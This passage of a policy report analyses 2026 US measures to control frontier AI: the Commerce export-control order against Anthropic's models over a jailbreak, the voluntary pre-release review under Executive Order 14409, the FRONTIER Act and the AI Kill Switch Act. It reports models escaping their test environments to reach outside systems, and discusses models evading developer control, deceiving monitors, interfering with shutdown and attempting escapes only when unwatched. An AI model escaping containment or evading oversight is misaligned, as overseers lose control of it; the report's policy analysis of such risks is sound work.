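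The government never stated how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow ones would therefore halt releases by every frontier company. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Those reports and Hegseth's public celebration of the order led some observers to suspect that officials were singling Anthropic out. That suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss without a published standard.

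Anthropic has proposed a system for scoring jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because the technique apparently required little more than a request to fix some code.

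An industry score would not establish when Commerce may act. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control in an existing category for newly identified technologies, with technical limits that apply to every developer. Companies would then know beforehand whether a model needed a license. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Kessler, by contrast, told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the administration's voluntary review.

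The order restricted access to the models but not training. Anthropic kept the weights, its American staff could still use the models, and the license requirement did not stop it from starting another training run. The company trained its new classifier while both models were offline. The order also could not affect Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that reproduced the same exploit demonstration, because it was addressed to Anthropic.

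Export law could still slow development by restricting who can work on the models. Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign-born, and those without citizenship or permanent residency lost access to the new models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. A similar but longer order could take much of a developer's research staff off its most advanced work, even though the company could keep training models.

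## Government review before a model is released

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The order set up a process for officials to examine the most capable models before their public release. Participation is formally voluntary for companies.

### From Mythos to the order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that preceded Mythos 5. It had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic withheld it from the public and shared it with 50 organizations that used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House objected to the company's plan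 to add another 70. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve existing users and the government.

Until then, the administration had shown little interest in AI safety rules. By early May it was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A day after that report, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

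An early draft of the executive order would have made review mandatory, Tom's Hardware reports. A later draft was largely voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Companies wanted 14 days, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. David Sacks had phoned to warn him that it would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. The call surprised White House staff who thought Sacks supported the order. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed a weaker version in private on June 2, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*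 (2026).

The final order cut the 90 days to at most 30. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Companies can avoid a delay only if they can hand over a nearly finished model while still preparing its launch. Sacks also said officials had agreed to review only models with a clear jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, rather than every new version. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the order.

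### The steps in the order

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design the review. It starts with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials must decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence agency, makes this determination after consulting White House and other security officials.

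Developers can't tell before a training run begins whether the model will be covered, whereas they could with a compute threshold. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be reviewed.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these partners, which are meant to be organizations that can use early access to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of critical infrastructure operators.

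The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as coming before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last and makes no one responsible for ending it. It also does not specify what officials should do if a model alarms them. The last clause of Section 3 rules out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under a general clause at the end of the order, no one has a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if a review ran past 30 days.

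Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have made the review mandatory, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new funding.

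### The testing role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Before the order, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did most of the federal testing of frontier models. NIST had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after their release. CAISI also told the public what it learned about models' capabilities, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

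The order moved the main decision to the NSA and left the Commerce Department, through NIST, with a consulting role. Days later the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Officials may have had reasonable grounds, since a public report on which model is best at hacking also helps attackers. But outsiders lost a source of government test results just as government testing began to affect when they could use a model.

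### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first major release to show how the new arrangement would work. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the export-control order against Anthropic. Instead it launched a preview for a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users that this was "at the request of the US government".

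The accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, writes that the administration approved access customer by customer. On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

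OpenAI's case went beyond the text of the order in two ways. The agencies had not finished the framework meant to govern reviews, and officials asked OpenAI to hold the model at the partner stage, although the order gives them no role in deciding when that stage ends. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

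### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been completed by its deadline. The next day officials went over it with companies at the White House. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), they did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies were allowed to see the details. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the rest of the framework. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers.

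The public therefore knows the framework mainly through leaks. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the most likely to be covered, while Meta and SpaceX might not be. Ramkumar's sources thought companies and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art.

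Open-weight models, whose weights are published, are exempt. The exemption includes Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July, by which time open Chinese systems rivaled leading American ones.

Exempting open models is odd from a safety standpoint, since nobody can recall published weights if a danger is discovered later. Amodei has called for mandatory review of both open and closed models. The exemption makes more sense given the limits of a voluntary program. Moonshot AI has little reason to volunteer for tests by the NSA, and reviewing only American open models would slow them while their Chinese competitors went ahead. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", according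 to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Releases since August

Google has since released two models in stages. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 with restricted access and opened it to developers on October 13. On October 28 it gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a group of cyber defenders, after voluntary testing with the US government, according to Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores*. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release on November 10 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

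| Model | Limited launch | Wider release | Days between | Known government role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | Cleared on July 8 | 12 | Asked for the limited launch, then cleared the broad one |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 | 13 | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | November 10 | 13 | Tested the model before the limited launch |

The gaps are almost identical, but Google said it used Carbon's to collect feedback and adjust its safeguards. A company may also prefer to release a model to defenders first for commercial reasons or to protect its reputation. Carbon's release is good evidence that staged release has become normal at Google, but it does little to show that officials held the model back.

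Officials have also tried to control which foreign governments test American models. In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on October 12 that the institute would again be able to test models before release. Asked whether this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. The policy changed twice in under three weeks, with no amendment to the order.

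### Whether the review is de facto licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that a series of steps added up to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Trump promised on June 2 that review would be voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, and two weeks after that OpenAI gave up an open launch at officials' request. Conner thinks that by the time the press reported a "green light", government approval had become part of releasing a frontier model. He also thinks every developer now treats what happened to Anthropic as a threat.

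Conner worries most about favoritism. Since nobody outside the process knows how officials choose trusted partners, an administration could in theory give early access to the Republican National Committee and not to its Democratic counterpart. It could also hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a rival's in which the president's family had invested. When the order came out, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar point about companies in conflict with the administration. These abuses are hypothetical, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes them easier to imagine. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

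The description also has support on the right. A June 26 post in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treated the GPT-5.6 launch as confirmation.

The administration replies that participation is voluntary, as the order provides. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, told a conference in Las Vegas that the framework has to stay flexible and that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours. On this view, an informal request that officials can drop after 12 days is much less burdensome than a license.

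The administration is right about the law, but companies may not feel free to refuse the review. Industry executives told the Journal that bypassing it would be risky, particularly if someone later raised a safety concern. Speaking to Congress in July about the export bureau's tools, Kessler, the bureau's head, had already hinted at a penalty for companies that didn't volunteer.

The evidence would be stronger if a company had skipped the review and suffered for it. Anthropic's case does not quite fit, because officials had reportedly helped test Fable 5 and approved its release before they opposed it. If that account is correct, approval under this system gives a company less security than a license, because a license holder usually knows the conditions and has some protection while it meets them.

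"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It is less certain that the term fits the Google models, and it probably does not fit companies outside the leading three or anyone who publishes weights.

Some people who want stronger rules still prefer this review to none. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group on AI risk, called the order "an important step in the right direction" but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. BGR considered a voluntary framework a workable starting point. The practical argument is that testers who get a model early can find dangerous abilities while few people have access, and defenders can use it to fix software before attackers get the same help. A voluntary review can do this when the developer cooperates, as the large developers mostly have.

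Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, also accepts the premise of government review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she notes that governments have for decades reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. She worries that an improvised process will become permanent before developers, researchers or the public have had any say in it.

### Training during the review

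The review can delay a model's release but does not slow its training. A developer may ask about a model still under development, but the order does not let officials pause its training. While officials test the finished model, its developer can use it internally, including for research on the next model.

The example run in the first section would take under five days using all of Meta's Prometheus site. A developer with that much computing power could complete six such runs during one 30-day review. Google announced Carbon 28 days after Argon, so a 30-day review of one model might not end before the next was ready. This is one reason the companies cared so much about the length of the review and Sacks's assurance that minor versions would be exempt.

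Companies halted frontier training on their own initiative in autumn 2026. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most advanced models after one escaped its test environment and reached the open internet, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety requirements. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That six-week delay is longer than the longest review under the order. Amodei also called for mandatory testing and for risk assessments that cover models a company uses only internally.

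In the accord that Trump and six company leaders signed on September 29, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and to cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A committee of each company's board is to receive the auditors' reports. But the accord gives the government no right to inspect or stop a training run. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

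### Proposed repairs

De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keep only the tests secret. Export rules have long worked this way. Officials published a key length for encryption software and performance figures for chips, so companies could work out their obligations without seeing any intelligence. She would not rely on training compute alone, because a developer can stay just below a threshold or add dangerous abilities afterwards with relatively little computing. A published number would serve as a first screen, and officials would update it as the technology changed, which partly answers Cairncross's complaint about obsolete rules.

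She would also let developers release a model by default once the review time runs out. Officials who wanted more time would have to cite a legal power and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. This would protect developers from open-ended delay, but if testers found something worrying on day 29, officials might have no legal power to cite for a delay. The default would work best alongside a statutory emergency order of the kind Congress is considering.

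Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) focuses on the NSA director's dual role of setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would test. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

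These centers would be independent of OpenAI and Google but much less independent of the government, since many of their contracts come from the Pentagon. They could catch technical errors in a review but would be less able to resist an administration that wanted to punish a particular company.

Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. About 100 organizations had approved access to restricted models in early August, and De Mooy points out that nobody outside the process knew why they had qualified. She expects researchers, small firms and civil society groups to lose out if access depends on negotiation.

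Google has already published criteria for Fairwind, the program through which it first released Carbon. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, and lists more than 650 partners. Partners must log each employee's use, carry out background checks and not share their access. The government could publish similar criteria without revealing how it tests models.

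Trump could make most of these fixes by amending the order or releasing the framework, but a lasting right of appeal would require an act of Congress.

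## The FRONTIER Act: audits and emergency stop orders by statute

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from training, releasing or internally using a frontier model, and would give the company a hearing and an appeal. It would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, OpenAI had said that month that models escaped their restricted test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and accessed systems at Hugging Face, an open-source AI company.

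Many AI policy specialists welcomed the bill. In *What They're Saying*, a set of comments collected by Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also saw flaws.

### Who is covered

The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages. A company's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

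| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on the risks of internal use |
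| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO) |

Revenue includes all income of a company and its affiliates, so Google's advertising sales would count. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute, an AI policy group, estimates in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) that the top tier contains roughly five companies.

A company enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending test. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation objects that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything, and proposes in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that passing either test should be enough. Parshall is more satisfied, because an earlier draft used revenue alone, so a lab without sales would have had no obligations. But such a lab would still have few obligations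 under the new version. It would have to report safety incidents, but not publish a report on a model it never deployed.

### What companies must report

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

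- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

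Developers would have to report some events even if nobody was hurt. A "critical safety incident" includes theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives are in immediate danger.

The bill does not define "loss of control". Parshall reads it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, which would include the Hugging Face incident, and he wants Congress to confirm this reading. He also warns that developers could dangerously reduce reports by training models to attempt escapes only when nobody is watching. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, has sought to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER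 Act* (2026).

A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its weights, and decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company could pass with a weak framework that met the minimum requirements.

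Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill gives officials no power to reject a company that files properly. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, while most other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

### How an IVO would work

An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework and practices are good enough to control catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organizations. Each applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods.

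The developer must give its IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the fixes are adequate. The developer must also publish a redacted version of the report.

The bill itself does not require a company to make the fixes its IVO recommends, though Commerce's rules could. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which has promoted the IVO model for years, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

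### An emergency order, day by day

Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's newest model could soon carry out a major cyberattack on its own. If the IVO decides that the catastrophic risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary has no deadline for responding and can act without a referral.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time. The table shows the longest sequence the bill allows before a renewal.

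| Days after the company receives the order | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | The Secretary must have notified Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the company made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

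A company can shorten this sequence by asking for a hearing sooner. If it asks on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. At the hearing the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order and share the information behind it.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the imminent risk has passed.

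The company cannot go to court until the Secretary issues a final order, except to raise constitutional claims. It can then ask the federal district court in Washington to set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful, and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force unless a court suspends it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this procedure could have ended before ordinary court review began.

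An emergency order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps the developer break the order, which could include a cloud provider. By default, the order covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would do little about published weights, because it does not bind people who downloaded a copy and have no connection with the developer.

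### Stopping a training run

No existing power clearly allows US officials to stop an American company's training run. The FRONTIER Act would fill this gap by letting the Secretary suspend "development" as well as deployment and internal use.

But the definition of a frontier model creates a problem for a first training run. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model partway through training may not have reached that number. The example run in the first section uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations over 100 days:

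10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^26) × 100 days ≈ 83 days

A company could argue that the Secretary had no power over the run until day 83. The Secretary could reply that the bill also covers companies that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and that this wording would make little sense if the power began only near the end of the run. Congress could settle the question by counting the operations a company plans to use.

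### What defiance would cost

A company that violates an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. If it ignored a provisional order and then a final one for the full 135 days, one continuing violation would cost:

135 × $10 million = $1.35 billion

A company needs at least $5 billion in revenue over 36 months, or about $4.6 million a day, to enter the top tier. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine of $10 million a day would be more than twice its daily revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the fine would equal about 7% of revenue while the violation lasted. If the forbidden model brought in more than $10 million a day, the company might make money by keeping it online.

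Officials have stronger ways to enforce an order. They could count several violations at once if, for example, the company both sold a model and used it internally. A court must order the company to comply once the government shows a violation. Anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably worry executives more than the fine.

### Weighing benefits against risk

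An IVO must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The bill requires it to consider the probability and size of both. The probability of a catastrophe is the hardest part to estimate. If a model could help someone start an epidemic that would kill a million people, a 1 in 1,000 chance means an average of 1,000 deaths, while a 1 in a million chance means an average of one. An assessor has no past cases to show which estimate is closer.

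Even with good estimates, an IVO would have to compare unlike things, such as faster medical research and a greater danger of cyberattacks, and the bill provides no method for doing so. It also lets benefits to a company's customers offset dangers to people who never use the model, and allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, accepts that AI is hard to measure and argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than Congress could update a statute. King also considers this flexibility the bill's greatest virtue. Their argument is strong for testing methods, which change quickly. But better tests can't determine how much danger the public should accept, and the bill leaves much of that decision to Commerce's rules and private assessors' judgment. IVOs would probably concentrate on things they can check,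 such as whether a company secures its weights and responds to warnings.

### Assessors chosen by the companies they assess

A very large developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. King traces the idea to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023. In these markets, licensed private regulators compete to meet goals that the government sets. King expects competition to reward good work because developers will avoid slow or incompetent IVOs.

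Developers may also avoid strict ones. With only about five companies in the top tier, an IVO that loses one client loses a fifth of its possible customers. The bill has several protections against this pressure:

- Commerce must write rules on conflicts of interest, and it must revoke the license of an IVO that loses its independence.
- An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified fails the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the company did not make the recommended fix.
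- The under secretary can order another assessment to check an IVO's findings.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs are independent.

The rules on payment are less complete. The bill bars companies from tying an annual auditor's fee to the audit's result, but it leaves the Commerce Department to set the corresponding rule for IVOs. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, has asked for clearer auditing provisions.

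The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organizations might take the job, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a financial reason to be strict and leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for careless work. Commerce could make IVOs more independent by assigning them to developers and collecting the fees itself, though this would end much of the competition that King values.

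### The Secretary's discretion

A Secretary of Commerce could protect a favored company by doing nothing. Parshall points out that the Secretary has no duty to act on a referral, and that only the IVOs of about five companies must make referrals. The under secretary would not need Senate confirmation and would have no fixed term. The bill provides no money for the new office.

Favoritism is a plausible danger, since House Democrats are already investigating Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for possibly favoring Nvidia. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to tell Congress about each emergency order, but not about referrals that didn't lead to an order. State attorneys general could ask to receive the referrals and might discover that the Secretary had ignored one, but they could not issue an emergency order themselves.

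A Secretary could also use the power against a company the administration dislikes. The bill offers better protection than Anthropic had in June, since the Secretary must explain the basis for an order, state how it can end, and publish final orders. But the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, and a provisional order can keep a model off the market for 45 days with almost no court review. Google released two frontier models within 28 days in autumn 2026, so a company could lose its lead during a 45-day suspension.

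The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office explains that the emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Parshall guesses that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive. An administration might still get around the procedure by giving another reason for a restriction. In his June letter, Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use Anthropic's models. A future Secretary could cite the same danger, and the company would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

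Parshall also criticizes the act because officials could not subpoena a company's documents after an incident. This is mainly a problem in the lower tiers, because for very large developers the under secretary can demand the IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials, or order a new assessment. Parshall would prefer something like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes under statutory powers. A similar board for cybersecurity, created by executive order, lasted only from 2022 to January 2025, when the administration dissolved it during an investigation.

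Employees may be the most likely to notice that a company is hiding a problem. They could report it to Commerce confidentially, but the bill does not protect them from being fired.

### A threshold that officials can only raise

The under secretary may raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of capability, a developer could match the example model with 6 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under the bill, even though the new model would be just as dangerous as one the bill covers.

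The bill directs the under secretary to set the threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking more efficient methods into account. Doing so could require a lower threshold, which the bill does not allow.

One reason to limit this power is that an official who could lower the threshold freely might extend the law to hundreds of smaller companies that Congress never meant to cover. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill was aimed at a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Officials also need to be able to raise the threshold as large training runs become routine, because some models above 10^26 may soon be far from the frontier.

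King and Parshall both want the under secretary to be able to lower the compute threshold. King would also let the under secretary raise it, and would cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities, however little computing its developer used. Under the capability test, however, a developer might not know that the law applied until after training. Using both tests makes sense, since officials would have early notice from training compute and could use capability tests to find models that fall below the threshold. The revenue and spending tests would still keep small companies out of the higher tiers.

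### Trahan's November rewrite

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill, but not its full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. The revision would require more incident reporting and leave stronger state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report, citing Politico, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

The revision would also make companies disclose their use of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors largely without people, and submit it to audits. The July bill would partly cover this work by requiring large developers to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and by having IVOs examine those risks. But it does not specifically require companies to disclose how much of their research is done by AI.

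A separate bill suggests what such a disclosure might contain. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan announced in August, would let federal testers ask developers for estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. The testers would also check whether a model can do AI research by itself. MeriTalk reports that participation would remain voluntary, whereas the duties in Trahan's bill would be mandatory.

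Auditors would need a careful definition of human involvement. A company could have an employee approve hundreds of AI-designed experiments a day without reading them closely, and report that a person had reviewed every one. Auditors would learn more from records of how long people spent on reviews and how often they rejected something than from the share of code that AI wrote.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

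Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced another shutdown bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to order shutdowns to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It would also require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down.

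| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices |
| Companies subject to orders | Any frontier developer | Those that sell or offer access to such a system and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| When the Secretary may act | A catastrophic risk is imminent | A serious incident has already happened |
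| Length of an order | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit stated |
| First appeal | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days |
| Court review | After a final order | Available within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The example run would take about 84 million H100 chip-hours, so it would pass the $100 million threshold if renting a chip cost more than about $1.20 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys a larger run, and some powerful models could fall below the threshold. But Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could move them in either direction, which the FRONTIER Act does not allow.

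Under the Kill Switch Act, incidents include a model interfering with an order to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Some of these incidents involve no injury, so the Secretary could act on an early warning sign, but not just because tests showed that a model was capable of causing a disaster.

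The act excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. OpenAI might have argued that the act did not cover the Hugging Face incident, which began in a cybersecurity evaluation. Officials could have answered that the exception stopped applying when the models left the test environment. The FRONTIER Act has no such exception for loss of control.

The Kill Switch Act is better suited to a deployed system that is already causing trouble. It lets officials order a proportionate response, such as blocking certain users. It also requires them to consider whether companies should have to be able to slow a system down or switch customers to an earlier version. These options would be useful if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The act does not expressly mention training, so the FRONTIER Act would give officials clearer power to stop a dangerous model before anyone outside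 the company uses it.

If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile them. The FRONTIER Act would block other federal action based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law authorizing that action specifically refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, so a company facing an order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it.

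## Bills to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence

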